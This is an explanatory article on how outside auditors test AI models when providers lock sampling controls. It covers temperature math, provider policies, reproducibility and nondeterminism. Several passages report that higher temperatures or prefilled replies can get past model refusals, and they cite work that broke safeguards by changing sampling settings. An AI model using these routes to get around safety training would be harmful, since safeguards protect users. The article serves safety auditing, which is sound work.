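# Auditing AI models from outside when providers fix the sampling settings

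## How a model's output is sampled, and which controls providers have withdrawn

In an external audit, people who did not build an AI model test how it behaves. They may want to know whether it explains how to make a weapon, scores job applicants differently depending on their names, or gets voting rules right. Most auditors don't have a copy of the model, so they send prompts to the provider's API, the interface that the company running the model sells access to for software developers, and record the responses.

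A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and software draws one of them at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal the first time and a full answer the second. For years providers let customers control that draw through *sampling settings*, which are parameters sent with the prompt. An auditor could request the most likely continuation at every step, with some hope that a colleague who sent the same request would get the same text. OpenAI removed these settings from its reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In 2026 Anthropic and Google did the same on their leading models.

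Providers could restore the withdrawn controls or give approved auditors access that ordinary customers lack. Auditors could instead send every prompt many times and report the statistics. Which response makes sense depends largely on what the controls did.

### From scores to a drawn token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling code then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

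```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [ exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + ... + exp(z_n / T) ]
```

Here z_i is the score of token i, n is the size of the vocabulary and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The code draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then scores the next position. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred draws, each depending on all the earlier ones.

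If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before the exponential is taken, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature T, the first token is exp(1/T) times as likely as the second, which is 2.7 times at temperature 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and roughly 22,000 times at 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so sampling code skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

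The effect compounds over a whole reply. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.67 at each of ten steps, sampling at temperature 1 would choose it every time in less than 2% of replies. At temperature 0.5 it would do so in about a quarter. In real text the probabilities vary more from step to step. Many tokens are nearly certain, while a few have close alternatives, and two replies tend to diverge at those few.

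Even with greedy decoding, which should make replies to the same prompt identical, served models mostly don't repeat their replies exactly, because the arithmetic on shared hardware varies slightly from one request to the next.

### The other settings

Two more settings cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p. In Google's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, so the model can draw the first or second token but never the third. In the earlier example, a top-p of 0.8 would keep the first two tokens and rescale their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. A top-k of 1 or a very small top-p amounts to greedy decoding.

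The seed is the starting number for the random number generator behind the draw. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the draw is the same even at a high temperature. Keeping the probabilities the same is difficult, so Google Cloud describes its seed as a best effort without any guarantee.

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave its tokens. In the example at temperature 1, they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The interface returns them as output, and they don't affect sampling. An auditor who gets them can tell from a single response that the second token had a 24% chance. Without them, the auditor has to send the prompt many times and count how often each token appears.

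A prefilled answer supplies the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Auditors use it to fix the reply's format, or to see whether a model that normally refuses a request will continue when its reply begins without a refusal. Forced tool use can also fix the format. A tool is an outside function that the model can call, such as a search or a form with fixed fields, and a model forced to use a form gives its answer in those fields.

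The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. This text is also sampled, and customers often don't see it. At high effort, a model may sample thousands of hidden tokens before the first visible word.

### The rise and fall of the seed

OpenAI introduced its seed parameter on November 6, 2023, as a beta feature on two models. It also began attaching a system fingerprint to each reply, a short code that identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration that produced it. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), outputs "will mostly be identical" across requests if the seed, the other parameters and the fingerprint all match.

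The demonstration that came with the announcement was less encouraging than its conclusion. OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a short news item about a journey to Mars, five times with no seed at temperature 0.7 and five times with a seed of 123 at temperature 0. All ten replies carried the same fingerprint. The second five were closer in meaning, with the average distance between replies falling from 0.114 to 0.045 on a numerical measure, but they still included four different texts. Four of the five shared their first two sentences and began to vary at the third.

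The seed probably didn't contribute to the improvement either. At temperature 0 there is no random sampling for a seed to control, so the experiment compared a moderate temperature with greedy decoding. A proper test would have kept the temperature at 0.7 in both batches.

OpenAI later began to withdraw the seed setting. In the developer forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user points out that OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, has no seed setting, and that the older Chat Completions interface marks it as deprecated. Another participant calls the 2023 launch a "false promise" and recommends setting top-p to one millionth, so that only the top-ranked token can be sampled. That advice is sound for models that accept top-p, but fewer and fewer of OpenAI's models accept it.

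### What the three providers accept in December 2026

OpenAI's restrictions are the oldest. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models and found that the 27 in the o-series and the GPT-5 family reject a temperature setting. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove temperature, top-p and the log-probability options from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none". GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the flagship of September 2026, do not, so developers cannot use these controls on those two models at all.

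The exception is of limited use to auditors because GPT-6.1 Terra runs with thinking set to medium effort by default. An auditor who turns thinking off to set the temperature is testing a mode that customers on the default setting never use, and the results may not apply to the default.

OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026. The entry describes changes to how the interface preserves earlier reasoning and handles instructions, but does not announce that the sampling settings have returned, so the GPT-6 rule most likely still holds.

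Anthropic began withdrawing these controls with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, told its customers that Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives the same notice for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Fable 5 followed on June 9. For requests through AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* allows temperature to be set to 1.0 or left unset, and top-p to be at least 0.99 but below 1. For the next version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* allows only a top-p of 0.99 and forbids setting both temperature and top-p in the same request. These options give users almost no control over sampling, because a temperature of 1.0 leaves the scores unchanged and a top-p of 0.99 removes only the least likely hundredth of the probability.

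Two newer Claude models seem to continue the policy. Dai and Fan found that Claude Opus 5 ignores the temperature, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four breaking changes from Opus 5, none of which concerns sampling. Claude Fable 5.2 reached Google Cloud on November 9, 2026. Its entry in the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* mentions no sampling controls, only a request setting for a faster mode.

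In 2025 Google still let users adjust the temperature of Gemini 3, but its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warned that values below 1.0 might cause looping or worse answers. In May 2026 users of Gemini 3.5 Flash complained in the forum thread *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* that the temperature and top-p controls had disappeared, though one of them said the API still accepted both. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* does send that model a temperature of 0 and a seed of 5.

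Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on July 21, 2026, the API has ignored temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Google announced that future generations would return an error instead. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the values that now apply to everyone as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. Auditors therefore at least know the distribution they are testing, which excludes the least likely continuations, together about 5% of the probability, at every step.

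It is less clear how Gemini 4 handles sampling settings. Google Cloud tells developers to remove temperature, top-p, top-k, prefilled answers and the penalties that discourage repetition from their requests, but doesn't say what happens if a request keeps the sampling settings. EvoLink, a reseller, reports that Gemini 4 Argon returns an error for a temperature or top-p outside the valid range. That would mean it accepts values inside the range, but the reseller's report is weak evidence. A single request can show whether Gemini 4 rejects a temperature of 0, but testing whether it applies that setting would take repeated sampling. Google Cloud doesn't list the seed among the things to remove, so it may still work as a best-effort control.

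| Models | Sampling settings | Lowest thinking setting | Default effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No custom temperature, top-p or log-probabilities | Low | Medium (6.1 Sol) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Temperature, top-p and log-probabilities only at effort "none" | None | Medium (6.1 Terra) | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Temperature ignored | Off | High | Dai and Fan; Anthropic |
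| Claude Opus 5.5 | No change from Opus 5 announced | Low | Medium | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Temperature 1.0 or unset; top-p 0.99 or unset; no top-k | Low | High | AWS |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Temperature, top-p and top-k ignored | Minimal | Medium | Google; Google Cloud |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | Developers told to remove them | Low | Medium | Google Cloud |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Gemini 4 Neon | Developers told to remove them | Low | High | Google Cloud |

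The difference between rejecting a setting and ignoring it matters more to auditors than to most customers. If an interface rejects the setting, the error stops the script and the auditor learns that the setting no longer works. If the interface ignores it, the script finishes, and the auditor may report "temperature 0" for replies that the provider sampled at 1.0. Intermediaries make this mistake more likely. Dai and Fan list Claude Sonnet 5 among the models that reject a temperature, but OpenRouter tells its customers that such a request will succeed and the setting will have no effect.

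A script can also lose control of the temperature without being edited. On October 8, 2026, Google replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If a script requested temperature 0 from the older model, that setting now has no effect.

As a substitute, Google suggests that developers who want more determinism write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that precedes a conversation. This may be good enough for a product, but it changes what an audit is testing, because the added rules make it a different prompt.

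### Other controls lost along the way

Providers withdrew prefilled answers at about the same time. Gemini 3.6 Flash returns an HTTP 400 (bad request) error if the last turn in a request belongs to the model. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the same error on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5 still supported forced tool use, but Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 do not. Anthropic suggests naming the tool in the prompt instead and setting a strict format for any call the model makes. The model may still not call the tool, so an auditor who used forced calls to collect ratings in a fixed form now has to account for missing answers.

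Switching thinking off has become harder too. Opus 5 allows it at high effort or below, but Opus 5.5 returns an error. Gemini 4 also returns an error for the "minimal" thinking level, which Gemini 3 Flash models accepted. Auditors therefore cannot compare Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 with and without reasoning to help determine whether a behaviour arises in the thinking or was there already.

The remaining control is the effort setting, whose default changes between versions. Anthropic's Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium. An auditor who leaves the setting out and changes only the model name therefore changes the effort as well, and could easily mistake the effect of less thinking for a difference between the models. Setting the effort explicitly removes most of the problem, but at the same setting Opus 5.5 still tends to think more per turn than Opus 5, especially at the two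 highest levels.

### How many models have locked settings

Of the 205 models that Dai and Fan tested, 33 offered no temperature control: the 27 from OpenAI, five from Anthropic (Opus 4.7 and later releases) and one from Google. Another 25 did not accept a seed. The 33 models without temperature control made up about a sixth of the catalogue, and Dai and Fan kept them in the study because leaving out OpenAI's reasoning line alone would have removed much of the frontier. The 33 include OpenAI models only up to the GPT-5 family, so GPT-6 is not counted.

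None of the 33 is an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Whoever runs an open-weight model also runs the sampling code, so they can set temperature, top-p, top-k and seed, read log-probabilities, and write the start of the model's answer. Examples include Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Google's Gemma 4 26B, so two of the companies that lock sampling settings on their flagship models also publish models with every control available. When an open-weight model is accessed through a hosting service, the host decides what a request may set. Access to these controls on open-weight models is of limited use to an auditor studying Claude or GPT-6.

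The study also shows what an auditor loses when sampling settings are locked. Dai and Fan gave each model strings of identical letters, asked once at every length how many letters there were, and scored each reply as exactly right or not. They requested greedy decoding wherever they could, reasoning that random sampling doesn't help answer a question with one correct answer. On the 33 locked models, each reply is a single random draw. A wrong answer at length 80 could therefore mean that the model always fails at that length or that it fails one time in ten, and one attempt per length can't distinguish the two.

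### What an audit finding claims, and what it means to reproduce it

An audit finding is a claim that a served system shows a defined behaviour at a certain rate on a defined set of prompts. The *served system* is everything that produces the response: the weights, sampling code, request routing, safety classifiers, any hidden instructions and the hardware. The *behaviour rate* is the probability that the system shows the behaviour on those prompts. The *grader* is the person, program or model that decides whether a response shows the behaviour. In a made-up example, two pharmacists judged that a certain model, at its default settings on a certain day, gave usable dosing advice for a restricted drug in 12 of 200 replies to 20 prompts.

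People who ask whether such a finding is reproducible can mean any of three things.

- **The same text.** A second auditor sends the same request and gets the same words. This takes greedy decoding or a working seed, and on top of that an unchanged system and identical arithmetic.
- **The same rate within error.** The second auditor gets different words, but a behaviour rate that differs from the first by no more than chance would explain. If the second team found the dosing advice in 15 replies out of 200, few people would call that a contradiction.
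- **The same conclusion.** The rate may move, perhaps because the second team wrote its own prompts or used a stricter grader, but the claim that rests on it survives: this model gives the advice more often than that one, or more often than some agreed limit.

When settings are locked, an auditor can't use the first kind, but the other two remain possible. Dai and Fan's repeat measurements suggest how much the three can differ. They used each model's right and wrong answers to estimate a boundary, the length beyond which exact counts are no longer the majority. Then they scanned ten models, nine of which had no temperature control, five more times each around that boundary.

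Individual replies varied between scans. All five GPT-5 scans agreed on whether the answer was right or wrong at only 54% of the lengths they had in common, whereas independent draws would have agreed at 65% on average. Replies that differ in correctness also differ in text, so the first kind of reproducibility fails. But the five boundaries for GPT-5 were 101, 102, 103, 103 and 101 letters. For each of the nine locked models, the boundary's standard deviation across scans was between 0.7% and 6% of its value. No two models whose original boundaries were more than 10% apart changed places in the ranking in any scan.

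Those figures make the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. The rescans began at 80% or more of the known boundary, so they could not have detected a model starting to fail much earlier. When Dai and Fan repeated scans of two models from much shorter lengths, the standard deviation was 5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A single scan could differ by 20 to 30% from the others of the same model, and they draw no conclusions from a difference of that size between two models.

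## The case for restoring sampling controls

The technology publisher O'Reilly has republished a detailed argument from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum for giving developers more control. Its subject is reliable software, but most of it also applies to auditing. The author argues that the interface is partly responsible when a model answers the same prompt in contradictory ways, though people blame the model. Providers hide numbers that the model has already computed and omit tools available to anyone running an open-weight model.

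The author wants providers to return the 20 most likely tokens at every position with their log-probabilities, and to show the model's reasoning in full. The author also wants developers to be able to write the start of an answer, stop it midway and continue from any point. The author calls withholding these features "a policy choice, not a technical limitation" and thinks most of them would cost almost nothing to provide. A provider that wants to keep its main interface simple could open a second one for advanced users.

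Unlike the article, a Gemini customer asks for control over temperature, in the forum thread *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*. The customer argues that nobody can properly reproduce a study run on locked, undisclosed settings, and that safety researchers need to test a model at different temperatures to find the limits of its safeguards. However, Google Cloud does publish the fixed values for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The thread also wrongly describes Claude Opus 4.8 as offering full control over sampling, which Anthropic had already withdrawn with Opus 4.7, as OpenRouter told its customers. The thread shows little more than that some paying customers object to the change.

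Sampling controls are useful to auditors mainly for replaying disputed findings, comparing models with less noise, testing safeguards at other temperatures, and reading small probabilities directly.

### Replaying a disputed finding

Suppose an auditor reports that a model gave dangerous medical advice, and the provider disputes it. With greedy decoding or a working seed, a third party could send the same request and get the same reply. The two sides could then argue about whether the advice was dangerous, instead of whether the model ever gave it. A published transcript lets people dispute the auditor's grading, but it doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Rerunning the prompt under locked settings may not settle the matter either. If the model gives the advice in 2% of replies, a provider that reruns the prompt 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it.

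In practice, replaying a prompt did not always reproduce the output, even at temperature 0. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to small open models five times each at that setting. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73.4% of the prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Larsen hadn't switched on the software options that force the hardware to repeat its arithmetic exactly, so a stricter set-up would probably have produced more identical texts. Google Cloud calls Gemini's responses at temperature 0 "mostly deterministic". According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a secondary source, Anthropic told developers that temperature 0 had never guaranteed identical outputs.

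Temperature 0 is still useful to someone who needs to reproduce a verdict but not the exact wording. Larsen had a larger Llama model grade each of Llama 3.1 8B's replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A single reply matched the majority grade of all five replies on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.0. With a model like this one, a second auditor who reran a test at temperature 0 would usually reach the same conclusion as the first.

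### Comparing models on the same random draws

Suppose one model answers "yes" to a question 30% of the time and another 32%. If each model draws its answer independently, the two answers differ in about 43% of pairs, mostly by luck. Now suppose both models use the same random number between 0 and 1. The first answers "yes" if the number is below 0.30, and the second if it is below 0.32. Their answers differ only when the number falls between those values, which happens 2% of the time, and the second model is always the one that answers "yes". The variance of the difference falls from 0.428 to 0.020, so an auditor needs only about 1/22 as many pairs to measure the gap with the same precision.

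Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, apply this idea to whole replies. At each step, their sampler adds a random number to every token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, each model still picks every token with its usual probability. But two models that share the random numbers will pick the same token wherever their probabilities are the same. The saving depends on how strongly the two models' scores, A and B, then move together:

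```
Var(A − B, separate draws) = Var(A − B, shared draws) + 2 × Cov(A, B, shared draws)
```

The savings on real models are smaller than in the yes-or-no example. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters at one level of precision. The saving reached 75% for sufficiently similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

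The method would therefore help most in comparing two versions of one model. It should also help when an auditor sends a single model two nearly identical prompts, such as the same job application under two names. It would help little in comparing Claude with Gemini, which probably differ too much. In its basic form, it also requires both models to use the same set of tokens. Benz and colleagues point out that the method can work on proprietary models if the evaluator can access their next-token probabilities. For comparisons between models from the same provider, a reliable seed could replace that access.

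Shared draws can also reduce the number of replies that need grading, because two identical replies cancel out when the auditor compares average scores. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes how to work out which replies still need a grade. Rankings based on a judge's choice between two replies need more care, because shared draws remove the wins that came from luck, which can reorder a group of three or more models. In a worked example by Benz and colleagues, the model that comes last with separate draws comes first with shared ones.

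Greedy decoding also removes sampling noise from a comparison, but it discards information that shared draws keep. If the next token is either a refusal or a compliance token, and one model gives the refusal a 51% probability while another gives it 99%, both models refuse under greedy decoding, so an auditor would see no difference between them.

### How safeguards change with temperature

In a temperature sweep, an auditor sends the same prompts at several temperatures and compares the results. Larsen did this with four open models, using harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered all 876 prompts five times at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku graded them. The table gives the share of prompts whose five responses at a given temperature did not all receive the same grade.

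| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Some of the disagreement came from the grader, which occasionally gave different grades to identical texts. At temperature 0, this explains the varying grades on at least 9 of the 81 prompts where Qwen 2.5's grades varied.

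The models became less consistent as the temperature rose, but they didn't comply more often. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of replies. Larsen suggests that some of the high-temperature replies may have been too incoherent to count as help, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models became safer.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, at higher temperatures. They used 2,650 prompts, about half of which a well-behaved model should refuse. They first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies per prompt at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They used the votes of three safety classifiers to decide whether each reply was a refusal.

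At temperature 2.0, the models still refused 91.9% of the time, on average, on prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. The lowest rate was 84%, for Qwen3.8-27B on a prompt set that includes disguised harmful requests. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten replies to each.

That last range overstates the danger of a high temperature, because ten draws would also produce some non-refusals at temperature 1.0, and some of the prompts were harmless ones that the model had wrongly refused. On prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the replies at temperature 2.0 were harmful.

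Commercial models have received less attention. In *Low Temperature Evaluations*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) tested six leading models on a scenario in which someone asks for financial advice that would break insider trading laws. Models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba gave such advice in roughly 3% to 5% of runs at temperature 0 and 30% to 50% at 0.7, with the steepest rise below 0.3. The model from the French company Mistral gave it at a high rate at low temperatures and less often as the temperature rose. The Claude and GPT models stayed near zero throughout. Henselmans and Prinzhorn conclude that evaluators should test the full range of temperatures at which people might use a model.

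The percentages come from only one scenario, so they may not carry over to other kinds of misconduct. Still, the opposite trends suggest that an auditor couldn't predict one model's response to temperature from another's. This is the best reason to run sweeps on models with adjustable temperature, including open-weight models and older commercial ones.

There is much less reason to test safeguards across sampling settings when the provider has locked those settings. If nobody can run Gemini 3.6 Flash at temperature 2.0, a safeguard that fails at that temperature puts no current user at risk. The lock may even make the model safer, because it blocks a known way around safety training. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work that disrupted the safeguards of open models just by changing the sampling settings. Testing a range of temperatures could still show how close a refusal is to failing,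 and what might happen if the provider changed its fixed temperature. But such a test would measure the model's robustness, while most audits examine how the model affects people who use it now.

### Reading a small probability directly

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether two drugs are safe to take together, and tells it to answer only "Yes" or "No". The correct answer is "No", but the model answers "Yes" 2% of the time. To estimate that rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 3,012 samples. If the interface returns log-probabilities, a single response is enough, because the log-probability of "Yes" is −3.91 and exp(−3.91) is 0.02. Benz and colleagues note that, for answers like this, an evaluator could also calculate the average difference between two models with no sampling error on any prompt.

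The log-probabilities an auditor reads have to describe the same distribution that customers get. Gemini 3.6 Flash samples with a top-p of 0.95. If "No" has a probability of 98%, it reaches that limit alone, and the sampler will never draw "Yes". A log-probability computed before this cut would suggest a 2% error rate when the true rate was zero. Providers may also alter the values. A participant in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guesses that OpenAI adjusts them to hide information about special tokens. An auditor can check the readings by sampling a few prompts many times and counting the answers.

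Most audits concern longer replies, in which no single token decides the outcome, but the opening words sometimes indicate what the whole reply will be. When Howard and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a set of harmful requests, 87 of its 91 greedy refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The probability of that opening would give a fair estimate of how often this model refuses such requests. This method would work less well for a model that words its refusals in many different ways.

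Reasoning models present a harder problem. The final answer depends on the reasoning text that comes before it, and the model samples that text too. If r1, r2 and so on are all the reasoning texts it could generate, the overall probability is:

```
P(Yes) = P(r1) × P(Yes | r1) + P(r2) × P(Yes | r2) + ...
```

One log-probability reading gives the chance of "Yes" after the one reasoning text the model generated. The more that chance varies between texts, the less a single reading helps. If the chance is 2% after every reasoning text, one reading is still enough. If it is 1% after half of them and 3% after the other half, the auditor has to average about 16 readings to get the same precision as before.

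But a model may settle on an answer while it reasons. If 2% of the reasoning texts lead to a certain "Yes" and the rest to a certain "No", every reading of the probability of "Yes" is close to 0 or 1. Averaging the readings is then no better than counting the answers, and the auditor needs 3,012 samples again. Reasoning models are probably closer to this case than to the others, since they reason to reach a conclusion before answering. Estimating the overall rate will therefore usually still take many samples.

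This limit applies to the models that auditors most want to test, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which always have reasoning switched on. By default, Anthropic also leaves the text of Opus 5.5's reasoning out of the response, so an auditor can't see what led to an unusual answer. The O'Reilly article calls for log-probabilities on the reasoning as well. These would show how likely each sampled text was, which could help explain a wrong answer, but the auditor would still know nothing about the texts the model didn't generate.

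### Why providers withdrew the controls

Google has given reasons for using the default temperature. In *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, a Google post from November 2025, Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) "strongly recommend" that developers leave it at 1.0. The post doesn't explain why, but Google's documentation includes a warning about looping and describes Gemini 3's reasoning as optimised for the default settings. For a similar fault, in which a model starts generating text endlessly, Google Cloud's general advice on Gemini is that raising the temperature to at least 0.1 may help.

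These are reasons to recommend a default, and Google could have kept the setting with a warning. Google gave no reason for going further in its notice that Gemini 3.6 Flash would ignore temperature. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests that developers control determinism with the thinking level or a fixed JSON format instead. A fixed format can force the model to answer "Yes" or "No", but it doesn't make the model give the same answer each time.

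Developers outside the companies have offered other explanations. Many believe that reasoning models work best at the sampling settings used in their training. During reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has sampled itself, so at a different temperature it may produce sequences it never learned to continue well. Google's remark about optimisation is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. Some developers also suspect that Google needs random sampling for SynthID, its hidden watermark for AI-generated text.

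The other common explanation is distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model to imitate an expensive one. A sampled token shows the imitator which word the model chose, while a list of log-probabilities also shows how likely each alternative was. The O'Reilly article describes protection against distillation as a reported motive for hiding the reasoning, and acknowledges that log-probabilities would make copying faster. Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 may decline requests to reproduce its internal reasoning, and labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic is clearly protecting the reasoning, but the label doesn't show whether it is protecting it from competitors.

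Neither explanation justifies withdrawing every control. If reasoning models work badly away from their usual temperature, providers have a reason to prevent greedy decoding and temperature sweeps. That reason doesn't apply to log-probabilities, which only show what the model computed, or to a seed, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The risk of distillation is a serious argument against giving everyone log-probabilities, but a seed would give a competitor hardly any extra information.

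The seed is therefore the easiest control to defend. Combined with a fixed temperature of 1.0, it would let auditors replay findings and compare similar models under the conditions customers get. The obstacle is technical, because the provider would have to make its shared hardware repeat the same arithmetic closely enough for the seed to reproduce outputs. Log-probabilities are harder to restore because the risk of distillation grows with the number released. A provider could limit that number or offer log-probabilities only to approved auditors.

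## The case for repeated sampling at the provider's own settings

The opposing view is that losing control of the sampling settings matters less than auditors think. Greedy decoding never reliably gave the same text twice, and customers can no longer use it on models with locked settings. An audit should instead estimate how often a behaviour occurs under the settings people use, by sending each prompt many times and counting the responses that show it.

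The argument for testing the settings customers use is hard to dispute for Gemini 3.6 Flash, because Google samples every reply at a temperature of 1.0. It is weaker for models that still accept a temperature. A company that sorts insurance claims with an older model may well have set the temperature to 0, and an audit of that product should do the same. The API's defaults also don't always match what the public gets, because a provider's own chat app can add hidden instructions. Auditors therefore have to specify which users' settings they are testing.

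### Why temperature 0 still varies

At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so any variation must come from the scores. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230, adding the first 4 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230. The same happens with the other two fours, so the total is 1230. If it adds the fours first, it gets 12, and 1230 + 12 is 1242, which rounds to 1240.

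Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, with code that shuffled and added up eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab thinks the common explanation for why a server would change the order is mostly wrong. That explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. But when the lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

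The order of the additions can change with the number of requests from other customers. A server processes many requests together in a batch to keep the chip busy. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add the subtotals. The same prompt can therefore lead to a different order of additions depending on how busy the server is, which the sender cannot tell.

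Rounding differences usually don't change which token greedy decoding picks, because the top token is far ahead of the others. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient. The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can reverse their order, so that greedy decoding picks "butter" instead, and the rest of the recipe may then be very different.

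Besides batching, reusing stored computations can also change a model's answer to the same prompt. Providers often store their computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same beginning comes in again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment in which this reuse changed some answers even though every request was sent alone, so that no other customer could affect it. When someone sends one prompt many times, the server may compute it in full the first time and reuse stored computations after that. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) also identifies the number of GPUs and their version as causes. It reports that the problem is worse in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and answer.

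A seed doesn't solve this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it controls only the draw and not the rounding differences.

### The Thinking Machines experiment and what followed

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

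More splits followed, and even the most common text appeared only 78 times. A second auditor would have had about an 8% chance of reproducing that text with one request. But both birthplaces are correct, so a grader checking facts would have passed the replies on either side of the first split.

The company then replaced the routines that add numbers in a batch-dependent order with *batch-invariant* ones, which add them in the same order however many requests the server is handling. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The company measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, running on one GPU. Generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one, about 62% longer than with the standard software.

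LMSYS took up the idea within two weeks. Its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) then pointed out that if one request in a batch on a shared server requires determinism, the whole batch has to use the slower routines. In one test, this cut the server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

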